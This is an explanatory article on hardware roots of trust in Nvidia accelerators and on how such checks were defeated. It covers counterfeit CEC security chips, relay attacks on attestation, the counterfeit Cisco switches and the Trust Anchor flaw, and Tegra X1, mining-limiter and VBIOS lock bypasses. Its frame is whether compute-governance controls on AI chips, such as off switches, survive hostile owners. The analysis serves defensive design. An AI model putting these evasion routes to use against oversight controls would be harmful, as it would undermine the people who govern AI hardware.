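Nvidia ran short of CEC1712 chips and decided to sell some boards without them. Its customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, lists six products: the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. Nvidia offered each one with and without the chip, under different part numbers, and recommended the version without it to customers who wanted the fastest delivery.

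The notice is undated, but Nvidia was selling both versions of the A100 by March 2022, when it revised that card's product brief. In the brief, NVIDIA (2022) calls the security hardware inside the GPU the "primary" root of trust and the CEC1712 the "secondary" one. The two documents divide the functions as follows:

| Function | GPU alone | CEC1712 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Yes | Yes |
| Secure firmware update | Yes | Yes |
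| Rollback protection | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking updates from the host | Yes, until the next GPU reset | Yes |
| Firmware attestation | No | Yes |
| Key revocation | No | Yes |
| Updates from outside the host | No | Yes |

The boards without the chip therefore kept the first four functions and lost the last three. NVIDIA expected the GPU's own protection to be enough for most customers. It advised customers with special regulatory requirements or higher security standards to check whether they used the missing functions.

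The A100 could evidently check its firmware and start without the CEC1712. On boards that had both, the CEC1712 checked the flash first, and the GPU then ran its own checks. Removing the first check made the boards less secure, but it did not let an attacker run arbitrary firmware on them.

For a remote customer, the loss was much greater. The A100 could not attest to its firmware, so a board without a CEC1712 could not prove what it was running. The GPU also could not revoke keys, so if one of Nvidia's signing keys leaked, these boards would presumably go on accepting firmware signed with it.

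The sales do not show that an A100 built with a CEC1712 would still work if someone removed the chip. The CEC1712 controls when the GPU can start on those boards, and Nvidia may have wired or configured the version without the chip differently.

With Hopper, Nvidia moved part of this work into the GPU. Each H100 has its own device key and signs its own attestation reports, so a customer checking what an H100 is running no longer depends on the external chip alone.

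### The claim about a counterfeit CEC1736

Participants in a discussion on the forum LessWrong considered how to build restrictions into AI chips, such as an off switch, that the chips' owners could not remove. One option was to put the controlling circuit on the same piece of silicon as the GPU. Some participants thought that even a state would find it hard to alter such a circuit.

Jonathan H, of the company TamperSec, replied that it would be easier for an attacker to read out the secret key an H100 uses for authentication than to edit its silicon, and "even simpler" to replace the CEC1736 on the H100's circuit board with a counterfeit.

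The comment dates from May 2025 or earlier. It included a promise to publish a paper on the possible attacks in two to three months, but no such paper seems to have appeared. The claim about the CEC1736 is one sentence long and isn't supported by an experiment or cost estimate.

TamperSec also has a commercial reason to emphasise physical attacks, although the claim still has to be judged on its merits. In a job advertisement, Jonathan H describes the company's product as an enclosure for AI hardware that stops attackers from modifying the chips.

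The comment may well be right about which chip the H100 uses. NVIDIA (2022) lists "Secure Boot (CEC)" as a supported feature in the product brief for the H100 PCIe card, but does not name the chip model. The card needs CEC firmware 2.0025 or later, whereas the older A100 needs 6.01 or later. The lower version number on the newer card suggests a new firmware series, and perhaps a new chip.

Replacing the chip is also plausibly the easiest of the three attacks, since it is the only one that works on the board alone. The counterfeit only has to behave in a way that the rest of the board accepts, without reproducing the CEC1736's silicon. The parts would probably cost little. Most of the cost would be the engineering work to find out what behavior the board requires, which an attacker would do once and could reuse.

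The attacker would still have to rework every board by hand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts attackers into three tiers and says the weakest will probably focus on logical flaws, such as badly enforced secure boot. Above that tier, it describes physical attacks as realistic "but still selective rather than industrial". That description would fit replacing the chip on a few cards better than on the thousands in a large data centre.

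### What the counterfeit could and could not do

If an attacker puts a counterfeit security chip on an H100 board and the board accepts it, the attacker's gain differs for each of the real chip's functions.

The counterfeit could skip the check on the flash and let the GPU start with altered contents. Microchip calls its controller a "trust anchor", and a counterfeit exploits the rest of the system's assumption that it can trust this chip. But as the Nvidia engineer explained in the forum thread about SEC2, the FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's firmware a second time. The boot ROM is inside the GPU, where the counterfeit can't alter it, and should reject altered FSP firmware.

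The result resembles an Ampere board without a CEC1712. The GPU still checks its own firmware but has lost the outside check. Nvidia considered this good enough for most Ampere customers, though those customers did not necessarily face a hostile owner.

The flash may hold more than the FSP's firmware, and Nvidia has not explained how the GPU checks the rest. A counterfeit might also be able to swap an image after the GPU checks it but before the GPU uses it. The FSP prevents this for firmware from the driver by copying it before checking it, but there is no public account of how it handles firmware from flash.

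The attacker would have a better chance with old firmware that has a known security hole, because its signature is still valid and the counterfeit chip would not enforce rollback protection. But the A100 also had rollback protection inside the GPU, and the H100 probably does too, although Nvidia has not documented it.

The counterfeit could also ignore revocation, which may be the most serious loss. On Ampere, only the external chip could revoke keys. If the same is true of the H100, an attacker with a leaked signing key could sign malicious firmware, and the counterfeit would accept it even after Nvidia had revoked the key. The FSP's boot ROM would accept it too, because the signature would be valid and the ROM would still trust the key.

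A counterfeit would make updates unreliable because, according to the same thread, the external chip "owns" the flash and is the root of trust for updating it. The counterfeit could report that it had installed a security update but leave the old version in place. It could also accept an unsigned image over the management connection, although the GPU would still make its own checks at the next start.

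Signing is much harder to fake. The genuine chip can sign reports about itself and the contents of the flash. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) states that all of Nvidia's external chips carry certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root certificate, and that Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else. A counterfeit can generate its own key but cannot get Nvidia's certificate for it. A verifier that asks for the external chip's report will therefore receive either nothing or a signature that fails verification.

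An attacker who has replaced the original chip might get round this by using the original, whose keys still work. They might connect it to a flash chip with unaltered contents and pass the verifier's requests to it. The original would then sign a truthful report about the wrong flash chip. This is a relay attack of the type Parno described for TPMs, with the genuine device only centimetres away. Nobody appears to have demonstrated it on an H100.

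The GPU's own report is a separate obstacle for a counterfeit chip. A participant in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. If an attacker alters the VBIOS in the flash and the GPU measures it correctly, the report will contain the wrong hash, which the counterfeit cannot correct because it does not have the GPU's attestation key.

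An old but genuine VBIOS is less likely to stand out. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that Nvidia has a separate file of reference values for each VBIOS version. The measurements of an old version could therefore match the file for that version. To detect it, the customer would also need a policy that rejects old versions, or Nvidia would need to have revoked that file.

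### The second failure an attacker would need

Replacing the external chip removes one of two checks. To run their own firmware on an H100, an attacker would probably also need one of the following:

- a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM, or a fault injection that makes it skip its check
- a stolen Nvidia signing key that the GPU still accepts
- an old, correctly signed version of the firmware with a hole that the attacker can use, if the GPU does not block it.

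Even then, the GPU's report might expose the attack. To satisfy a careful remote customer, the attacker would have to corrupt the GPU's measurements, steal its device key or relay a report from another GPU.

The three attacks in Jonathan H's comment therefore produce different results. Someone who extracts the device key can sign false reports for as long as Nvidia doesn't notice. Someone who successfully edits the silicon could disable a check inside the GPU itself. Counterfeiting the CEC1736 is probably easier than either, but it achieves less.

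The claim would be much stronger if the external chip alone enforced a rule. If a manufacturer put an off switch or a licence check only in the CEC1736, and the GPU accepted any chip in that position, a counterfeit would defeat the control completely. The LessWrong discussion was about a similar question. This weakness is a good reason to put such controls inside the GPU.

An attacker might also leave the card alone, because the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers, is the easiest target. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security firm Eclypsium on what altered firmware and system software could do to an AI model. For example, a small change while the model is running could make it more likely to write a particular kind of insecure code. A counterfeit chip makes more sense for someone who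 already controls the host and wants to defeat protections that the host cannot switch off.

Several facts would settle how useful a counterfeit is, and Nvidia has not published them:

- which CEC model the H100 uses, and whether every H100 board has one (the engineer on the forum writes "if present")
- whether the GPU authenticates the external chip, and whether it would start without one
- which parts of the flash the GPU checks for itself, and whether it copies them first
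- whether the GPU can revoke keys and refuse old firmware without the external chip's help
- whether the GPU's attestation report contains anything that identifies the external chip.

The second and the last of these matter most. If the GPU required a signed response from a particular CEC1736 before starting, a counterfeit would fail immediately. If the GPU's report identified its external chip, a verifier could at least detect a mismatch between the two.

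These questions concern the board's design, and an enclosure is only one way to deal with them. Harrison and colleagues are concerned that recent research on circuit boards concentrates on detecting tampering through inspection and electrical measurement. They point out that the well-known attacks cited in such papers came from mistakes in implementation and security architecture. On this view, Nvidia's best defence would be a GPU that does not trust an unauthenticated neighbouring chip. An enclosure would still help with boards already in use, because their design is fixed.

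### External and internal identities in GB200 systems

Nvidia continued to use external security chips in the Blackwell generation. Its GB200 NVL systems fill a rack with compute trays, which hold the GPUs, and switch trays, which connect them. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains that a component's signing key may be in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM. For the switch tray, it lists these:

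| Where the key is | What it attests to |
|---|---|
| External chip for the BMC | The BMC's firmware |
| External chip for the FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) | The FPGA's configuration |
| External chip for the tray's processor | The processor's startup firmware |
| External chips for the two NVSwitch chips | The switches' firmware |
| TPM | The operating system's bootloaders and some startup settings |

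The external chips use SPDM, a standard set of messages for requesting certificates and signed measurements from a component. They sign with 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. Each one protects two flash chips and reports on both, as well as on the two areas of internal flash that hold its own firmware.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* gives the values a verifier should expect from each external chip and the component it protects. It gives only one set for the two switches. They should run the same firmware, except for a short time when an administrator has updated one but not yet the other.

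A counterfeit chip on the switch tray would have the same difficulty signing reports as one on an H100 board. But the table lists no separate key inside the NVSwitch chip, so a verifier would have no second report to compare with the first. If an attacker kept the original external chip answering from somewhere else, the verifier might not notice.

The way the tray collects reports adds a small risk. The BMC gathers them from the external chips and passes them on. A verifier can supply a 256-bit nonce, but this is optional in one of the two interfaces NVIDIA documents, and the BMC chooses the nonce if the verifier doesn't. In that case, the verifier cannot rule out that a compromised BMC is replaying an old report.

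Other components have their identity on the die. According to the IETF page, Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network adapter, which GB200 systems also use, has a DICE root of trust and answers SPDM requests itself. The switch-tray page does not cover the GPUs, but they presumably have their own device keys, as the H100 does. If so, GB200 systems use internal identities for the GPUs and network adapters and external ones for most parts of the switch tray.

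Newer products seem to be moving further towards internal identities. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink6 switch chip and recent NVIDIA network adapters among the devices that support attestation. The move would repeat the change from the A100, which relied on a neighbouring chip to attest to its firmware, to the H100, which signs its own attestations. However, a later version of the guide, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, still lists external chips as supported devices.

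### Security bulletins

NVIDIA publishes security bulletins on its website and, since October 2026, on GitHub as well. None of them appears to name the CEC1712 or the CEC1736. There have been bulletins about other parts that do related work:

- In March 2025, GBHackers (2025) reported two flaws in Nvidia's Hopper HGX systems, which hold several GPUs on one baseboard. An attacker could exploit the one in the VBIOS without physical access and might crash the GPUs that customers share. Nvidia fixed both flaws with a firmware update.
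- The UAE Cyber Security Council passed on a warning about the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer. A critical flaw in a component called SROOT gave privileged users access to protected areas of the chip, and they might have been able to run their own code there.
- Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw in a microcontroller on boards for the B300, a later Blackwell GPU. A patch is available.

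The DGX Spark flaw is the most relevant to the counterfeit because an attacker with a counterfeit would need a similar fault in the H100. The flaw shows that protected parts of an Nvidia chip can have serious faults, but it affected a different chip, and there is no sign that the H100 shares it.

The lack of bulletins about the CEC chips is only weak evidence that they are secure. Bulletins normally cover flaws that a manufacturer can fix or work around, and a firmware update to the genuine chip would not protect against a counterfeit. Nvidia might not treat chip replacement as a vulnerability, since its threat model for confidential computing excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" without defining them.

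## Counterfeit Cisco switches that passed their own startup checks

Counterfeiters have sold network switches with altered security hardware, though nobody has publicly shown a counterfeit CEC1736 working on an H100. The best-documented case of this involves counterfeits of the Catalyst 2960-X, a Cisco switch that connects the computers on an office network. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security firm F-Secure took two of them apart and worked out how one got past Cisco's checks.

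### How the counterfeits came to light

In autumn 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on some of its switches, and they stopped carrying traffic. The console, a text interface for managing the switch, still worked but displayed a warning that Cisco might not have made the device. Reinstalling the old software did not help. The company learned that the switches were counterfeit only when it tried to negotiate replacements with the vendor. It then asked F-Secure to check them for a backdoor, a hidden way in for an intruder.

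The F-Secure team compared a genuine switch with two counterfeits, which the report calls A and B. Counterfeit A still worked and ran older software, while B had failed after the upgrade. On the outside, the counterfeits differed from the genuine switch only in details, such as port numbers printed in bright white instead of grey. Inside, both lacked Cisco's holographic sticker.

### What the switch checks when it starts

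The 2960-X has a commercial processor chip from the company Applied Micro. The chip includes a small security processor called SLIMpro, which acts as an on-die root of trust. Little documentation is public, so Janushkevich pieced the startup sequence together partly by inference:

1. SLIMpro starts first. It loads its own program from a small memory chip on the board and checks the contents of the switch's main flash chip.
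2. The main processor runs a first bootloader, which has SLIMpro check the signature of a second bootloader.
3. The second bootloader has the signature of Cisco's operating software checked in the same way, and then starts that software.
4. The operating software tests whether the switch is genuine Cisco hardware. If the test fails, the switch does not work.

Steps 1 to 3 are secure boot, which protects the switch from altered software, while step 4 protects Cisco from copied hardware. The counterfeiters only needed to defeat step 4, but the test in that step is part of Cisco's signed software. To change its result, they had to alter that software and therefore defeat secure boot as well.

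### How Counterfeit A got past the checks

The operating software stored on Counterfeit A had the same hash as Cisco's official copy, so an auditor comparing the two files would have found no difference. The counterfeiters had added code to the second bootloader that changed the software in memory at every start, after the bootloader had loaded it and the signature check had passed. The changes were few and small, and most of them made certain functions always return success.

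The second bootloader no longer matched its signature, so the switch should have rejected it at step 2. It passed because the counterfeiters had attached a tiny circuit board to the memory chip that holds SLIMpro's program. The board carried a chip whose markings they had erased.

The F-Secure team recorded the traffic between that memory chip and SLIMpro and found that SLIMpro read its program twice, apparently first to check the signature and then to run the program. The added chip let the genuine program through the first time and changed some of its bytes the second time, so SLIMpro ran an altered program after checking the genuine one.

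The changes made the function that compares two hashes check only the first two bytes under certain conditions. The switch's signatures use SHA-512, whose 64-byte hashes are practically impossible to match by chance. But about one file in 65,536 will match any given two bytes, so a forger can make trivial changes to a file until it passes. Janushkevich could explain how this defeated the check on the first bootloader, but had to assume that a second condition in the code defeated the check on the altered bootloader.

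The team also swapped the main flash chips of a genuine switch and a counterfeit. The genuine switch would not start with the counterfeit's flash, but the counterfeit started its bootloaders normally with the genuine flash. This is good evidence that Cisco's secure boot caught altered software on an unmodified board, and that the counterfeiters needed to tamper with SLIMpro to get past it.

### The flaw in the genuine design

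Genuine switches also read the program twice, so they have the same flaw, a time-of-check to time-of-use error like the one in the attack on DICE attestation. The counterfeiters did not have to steal Cisco's signing key or break any cryptography.

SLIMpro could have avoided the problem by copying the program into memory inside the chip, then checking and running that copy. Nvidia's FSP does this with the firmware it receives from the driver. Cisco probably could not fix switches it had already sold, because the error is in SLIMpro's ROM. Cisco opened an investigation after F-Secure published its findings.

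### Counterfeit B and the question of backdoors

Counterfeit A was fairly cheap to make, since the counterfeiters added a part to a finished board. For Counterfeit B, they redesigned the board and replaced the memory chip with an unidentified one. Janushkevich concludes that this required considerable investment, and that the makers either had access to Cisco's design files or put great effort into reproducing them from genuine boards.

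The unidentified chip supplied data that seemed to be encrypted, and the team could not analyse it. The report treats B as a more polished version of A, which is plausible, but only A directly shows how the check was defeated.

F-Secure found no backdoor in either switch and expressed "a reasonable level of confidence" in that result. The evidence is strong for Counterfeit A, because its SLIMpro program matched the genuine one except for the added chip's changes, which served only to get past the checks. A backdoor in Counterfeit B is harder to rule out because the team could not read the corresponding program.

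Janushkevich said in Channel Futures' *Counterfeit Cisco Switches Investigation Finds Security Posture Weakened* that the counterfeiters probably only wanted to make money, but attackers who want a backdoor use the same approach. Even without a backdoor, the fakes were less secure than real switches. Secure boot no longer worked, so an intruder who broke in over the network could more easily plant lasting malware.

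### Why an upgrade exposed them

The upgrade almost certainly overwrote the altered bootloader with a genuine one. After that, nothing changed the operating software in memory, and the software's hardware test failed. Counterfeit B's console still reported valid signatures during the same startup. That report was correct for the operating software, which was now genuine Cisco code.

The buyer was lucky, because a more careful counterfeiter might have blocked upgrades or altered the new bootloader as well. Janushkevich notes that counterfeits often run smoothly for a long time, and nobody knows how many similar switches are still in use.

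The hardware test ran on the hardware it was testing, so counterfeiters could change the result. Remote attestation avoids this by making the pass-or-fail decision on someone else's computer.

### The flaw in Cisco's Trust Anchor

A year before F-Secure's report, researchers at Red Balloon Security had defeated a different Cisco root of trust, the Trust Anchor module, which underpins secure boot in many Cisco routers, switches and firewalls. In the versions they studied, the module runs on an FPGA, a chip whose configuration file defines its circuits. The FPGA loads this file from a separate flash chip, where it is "stored unprotected", according to Red Balloon as quoted by SC Media.

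Anyone who can write to that flash can therefore redesign the root of trust. Kataria, Housley and colleagues (2019), in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, edited the configuration file directly. Such files are hard to interpret, but the parts that control the chip's inputs and outputs are relatively simple, and the researchers concentrated on those. They could bypass everything the module did, including secure boot, and hide lasting malicious code in both the FPGA and the main processor. Red Balloon Security's summary, *Thrangrycat* (2019), titled with the researchers' nickname for the flaw, reports that an attacker could also lock out future updates.

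An attacker with full administrative control of the router's software can rewrite the file without physically modifying the hardware. Red Balloon found a second flaw, in the web interface of Cisco's IOS XE operating system, that could give a remote attacker this control. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, the attacker would first have to log in.

### Cisco's response

Red Balloon disclosed the flaw on 13 May 2019, and Cisco published an advisory the same day. Cisco (2019) attributes the flaw to an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates. The final version of the advisory lists more than 130 affected products, but not the Catalyst 2960-X, so the counterfeiters were exploiting a separate problem.

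Cisco emphasises that an attacker would need administrative privileges, access to the underlying operating system, and an exploit written for the particular hardware platform. The company knew of a working demonstration on one router, the ASR 1001-X, but of no malicious use.

Cisco offered free updates but did not expect to release some of them until January 2020. There was no workaround in the meantime. In most cases the customer had to reprogram a low-level component on site, and a failure partway through could leave the device unusable.

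Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor at all, according to Tenable. Red Balloon Security attributes the flaw to the Trust Anchor module's hardware design. In its notice *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, agreed with Red Balloon that the flaw affected the module.

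Both sides may be right about different attackers. A better check on updates can stop an intruder who works through the router's software, but it would probably not stop an owner who rewrites the flash chip directly if the FPGA loads whatever the chip contains.

### How the two failures compare

| | Counterfeit A | Trust Anchor flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The security processor's program, as it loads | The FPGA's stored configuration |
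| Where the genuine version is | A separate memory chip | A separate flash chip |
| Why the change works | SLIMpro checks one reading and runs another | The FPGA loads an unprotected file |
| Access needed | Physical | Administrative, possibly remote |
| Known use | Counterfeiters sold it to customers | Researchers demonstrated it |

In both cases, the root of trust depended on a file from another chip on the board. The 2960-X's design was reasonable, since SLIMpro did check a signature, but it contained a mistake. The Trust Anchor's problem was more basic because its designers left the file that defines the root of trust where other software could change it.

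An accelerator that keeps firmware in external flash could have either weakness, and Nvidia has not published enough to rule either one out for the H100.

### What the survey of fifty attacks found

Harrison and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis in their review of circuit-board attacks, though they do not discuss either Cisco case. They sort the attacks by the missing defence. Some systems did not check stored code, for example, and others sent secrets across the board unencrypted or trusted a neighbouring component without authenticating it. A final category holds attacks that no such defence could have prevented.

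Most of the attacks fell outside that final category. The devices attacked usually had no serious protection against someone with access to the board. Voting machines from the early 2000s, for instance, did not check their startup code, and one research team installed a chess program on one. Apart from some small chips that fault injection broke, only the first Xbox and the Xbox 360 had security architectures that were designed to resist board-level attacks and failed.

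One attack in the review closely resembles the part added to Counterfeit A. The researcher Trammell Hudson built a device that sits between a server's BMC and its flash chip and alters the firmware as the BMC reads it. Signature checks defeat such an implant if the chip runs the copy it checked. In Counterfeit A, SLIMpro checked a signature, but the implant still worked because SLIMpro read the code twice. Harrison and colleagues argue that signature checks defeat such implants, however small and wherever they are. They would presumably call the double reading an implementation error, and they accept that such errors can ruin a good design.

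### Making chips authenticate each other

The review recommends that chips authenticate each other, which they can do with certificates or a shared secret. They can then set up an encrypted channel and detect any altered messages on it. An attacker usually has to open a chip to get its key, so a cheap attack on the board becomes an expensive attack on the chip.

A TPM does not check that it is communicating with a genuine processor. It assumes that it and the main processor always restart together, and that the first software to contact it afterwards is trustworthy. An attacker with access to the board can restart the TPM alone and send it measurements of good software while the computer runs something else. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the TPM should require proof that the processor is genuine.

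Mutual authentication would not have protected the Cisco switch, because a plain memory chip cannot authenticate itself. The processor has to verify the data it receives from such a chip, and SLIMpro did this badly.

The authors admit several limits:

- The argument assumes that the inside of a chip is safe, which may not hold against a state.
- Power supplies, buttons, analogue sensors and simple logic circuits cannot use cryptography. An attacker can still manipulate a chip through them.
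- Cryptography cannot prevent someone from destroying a board, or from hiding a microphone on it that uses only its power.
- Some attacks infer keys from tiny variations in a chip's timing or power use. Designers can make these harder but may not be able to eliminate them.

Cost is another obstacle. The paper suggests that many manufacturers may have left out these defences because resisting board-level attacks was not a business requirement. Authentication can also get in the way of repairs, since a phone that accepts only certified screens rejects harmless uncertified replacements as well as malicious ones.

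To address the gaps, Harrison and colleagues recommend tamper detection, such as sensors that pick up changes in a board's electrical behaviour. But they found few measurements of how subtle real attacks can be or how reliably detectors catch them, so nobody yet knows how much protection the sensors add.

### Counterfeit AI accelerators

Much less is reliably known about counterfeit accelerators. As of 2026 there is no well-known teardown of one comparable to F-Secure's study, and neither the Cisco research nor Harrison's review covers them. Two kinds of fraud need separate treatment because they have different victims.

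The first is a fake or relabelled card, perhaps an older or cheaper model that the seller passes off to the buyer as an expensive one. The electronics trade has a long record of such fraud. Levine's *The Die is Cast* recounts how in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on part numbers that did not exist. It received 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from a handful of them. The test shows that some sellers will supply fakes on request, but it involved military-grade chips, so it doesn't show how common fake accelerators are.

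A complete copy of an H100 would be far harder to make than a copy of the Cisco switch. The switch uses a processor that Applied Micro sold commercially, so a counterfeiter could build a working board around a genuine processor. Only Nvidia supplies the H100's GPU, so a fake that performs like an H100 would almost certainly need a genuine GPU, such as one salvaged from another card. A relabelled cheaper card would be slower.

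Attestation should expose a card relabelled as an H100, because the card has no H100 device key to sign with. But the buyer has to run the check on a computer the seller does not control. Attestation is less useful for the Ampere cards that Nvidia sold without a CEC1712, since they cannot attest to their firmware.

The second kind is a genuine accelerator with a fake security chip. The card's owner would probably be the one who installed it, to defeat a restriction or deceive a remote customer. There is no well-documented case of this on an AI accelerator.

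The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. The IT company discovered its fake switches when an upgrade failed, and an owner who had fitted a counterfeit chip on purpose would have no reason to report it. Inspection may not give a definite answer either. Levine wrote in 2020 that no test could establish for certain whether someone had tampered with a chip, and that the most thorough methods destroy the chip.

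## How Nvidia's earlier firmware locks were broken

Nobody seems to have published a successful attack on the H100's startup checks, but owners of older and cheaper Nvidia chips have been breaking similar checks since at least 2017. They wanted to run their own software on a games console, mine cryptocurrency at full speed, or get more out of a cheap card.

### The boot ROM flaw in the Nintendo Switch

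The Nintendo Switch, a games console from 2017, uses Nvidia's Tegra X1, which combines a processor and a GPU on one chip. Like the H100, the Tegra X1 starts from code in ROM. In April 2018 several groups disclosed a flaw in that code that let anyone with physical access and a USB cable run their own code on the console.

*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) explains how the flaw arose in the chip's recovery mode, which lets a manufacturer load software over USB if the normal startup fails. The ROM accepts only signed recovery commands, but it stores the incoming data before it checks the signature. A mistake elsewhere in the USB code let the connected computer decide how many bytes the ROM copied, up to 65,535. A copy that long overran the space reserved for it (a buffer overflow) and overwrote the memory that determines which instructions run next.

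The signature check worked, but the attacker took control before the ROM reached it. The ROM had not yet locked anything, so the attacker's code could read the keys in the chip's fuses and load any software onto the main processor. Temkin found that the ROM lacked the defences that make overflows harder to exploit on ordinary computers, apparently because its designers wanted to keep it small and simple.

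fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* calls the flaw "so obvious" that several people had discovered it independently. Temkin published partly because another group had announced plans to sell a similar exploit.

### Why Nvidia could not repair chips it had sold

Software updates can't change a ROM, so Nvidia gave the Tegra X1 some fuses that hold small corrections to the ROM code. But when a manufacturer finishes a production device, it blows another fuse that blocks access to the correction fuses. After that, neither an attacker nor Nvidia can add a correction.

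Temkin therefore proposed no solution for consoles that customers already owned, but Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws* records that a revised version of the Switch's chip fixed the flaw. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in its catalogue of threats to embedded devices, gives the Tegra X1 as an example of an unpatchable root of trust and warns that owners may have to replace such devices.

Cisco also used the Tegra X1 in some products. According to Cisco (2018), a software update permanently disabled recovery mode, even if the customer later reinstalled older software. The flaw was still in the ROM, but an attacker could no longer reach it. This approach works when the owner wants the protection, but a Switch owner who wanted to run their own code could decline the update.

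### Nintendo's second attempt

Nintendo responded by moving the root of trust to TSEC, a separate security processor in the Tegra X1 that normally handles copy protection for video. TSEC uses a Falcon microcontroller, from the same Nvidia family that starts Ampere GPUs, and has its own memory and secure boot.

plutooo, in *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, describes the new startup sequence, which Nintendo introduced in November 2018. The TSEC halted the processor that attackers could control, decrypted the next bootloader using keys that nobody had yet extracted, and restarted the processor with clean code. In principle, it no longer mattered that the ROM was broken.

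hexkyz and SciresM (2021), in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, recount how they and others defeated this as well. They found three main weaknesses:

- **The TSEC's surroundings.** The researchers controlled the rest of the chip, so they could redirect the TSEC's memory accesses to copies they had prepared. The TSEC read the values it expected, decrypted the bootloader and exposed the keys. Nintendo blocked this method a couple of months later.
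- **The signature scheme.** The scheme depended on a value that only Nvidia was supposed to be able to compute. Bugs in Nintendo's own signed firmware let the researchers make the chip compute it for them, and they could then sign their own code.
- **The ROM that checks signatures.** Memory transfers that began just before this ROM ran could finish while it was running and overwrite its working data. The researchers used this to choose which signature the TSEC treated as valid.

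The two researchers behind the third attack could not read the ROM's code, because the chip allows it to run but not to be copied out. They worked out its behaviour by trial and error, which took them 300 to 400 hours in February 2019. They conclude that a determined attacker will eventually exploit code even if it is hidden.

The researchers recovered Nvidia's signing key for the TSEC and another for the Falcon that manages the GPU's power. They could make the chip use its most deeply protected keys, but they couldn't read those keys.

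plutooo obtained the secret keys themselves through fault injection. At a voltage well below normal, the main processor kept working but the TSEC made occasional errors in its encryption. plutooo collected a few thousand wrong results and calculated the keys from them. This needed no laboratory equipment, because the chip can adjust its own supply voltage and plutooo could already run code on it. plutooo published only hashes of the keys, which can prove possession without giving the keys away.

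### Which GPUs had the Falcon flaws

The researchers wrote that the ROM flaw affected every Falcon with the cryptographic unit and that Nvidia could not fix it in existing hardware. Nvidia's account is narrower. The day after the write-up appeared in November 2021, the company published two records that closely match it but do not name it.

NVIDIA's *CVE-2021-23201* describes a flaw that lets a privileged user "generate valid microcode", meaning firmware that the microcontroller accepts as genuine. It lists four GPU generations (Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing) and four Tegra chips. NVIDIA's *CVE-2021-23217* covers the badly timed memory write and lists only Maxwell, one Pascal chip and three Tegra chips.

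The problem extended beyond consoles to data-centre GPUs, because Volta includes the V100, which many people used for AI. Neither record lists Ampere. Saudi CERT's *NVIDIA Updates* (2021) shows that Nvidia's wider notice did cover Ampere, but perhaps only for lesser flaws. One of these, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2021-34399* (2021), could leak leftover data and affected a workstation with A100 GPUs.

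### The mining limiter

In February 2021, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card it had limited to half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to leave more for gamers.

Nvidia said that removing the limit would take more than changing the driver. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes a company spokesperson describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

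A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit by releasing a developer driver, version 470.05, that contained code meant for internal use. According to HEXUS, a tester measured 21.7 million hashes per second with the standard driver and 41 million with the new one. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies had already spread widely online.

*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the RTX 3060 accepted the unthrottled driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux. Some other checks still worked, and testers could unlock only one card at a time.

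The handshake may have worked as Nvidia designed it. A valid signature proves that the driver came from Nvidia, but not that it enforces Nvidia's policy. If a rule exists only in the driver, Nvidia can undo it by mistakenly signing and releasing one version without it.

A verifier using remote attestation could have rejected that driver version, but miners had no reason to submit to such a check, so the card had to enforce the rule itself.

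Nvidia put stronger versions of the limiter on later cards. In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from the company, including source code for drivers and firmware. AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* reports that the group threatened to release a way around the limiter. That May, the mining company NiceHash released software that ran most of the limited cards at full speed. It is unclear whether the stolen code played any part. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limiter with little purpose.

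### The firmware tools of 2023

Nvidia locked the VBIOS, the card's startup firmware, for a different reason. Around 2010, fraudsters were loading the wrong firmware onto graphics cards to pass them off as other models. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*, Nvidia responded by enforcing signatures from the GeForce 900 series onwards.

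In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that got around some of these restrictions. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) describes two different abilities:

| Cards | Load firmware the owner has edited | Load unedited firmware from another card |
|---|---|---|
| Up to RTX 20 series (Turing) | Yes | Yes |
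| RTX 30 and 40 series (Ampere and Ada) | No | Yes |

Owners of older cards could freely change power limits, voltages and fan speeds, but owners of newer ones could only choose from firmware that Nvidia had already signed. Swapping firmware was still useful, since a cheap card could run a premium model's firmware with a higher power limit.

Both tools were lightly edited copies of Nvidia's own program for installing firmware, so at least some of the restrictions must have been in that program, which ran on the owner's computer, where the owner could remove them. A check inside the GPU would have been much harder to bypass.
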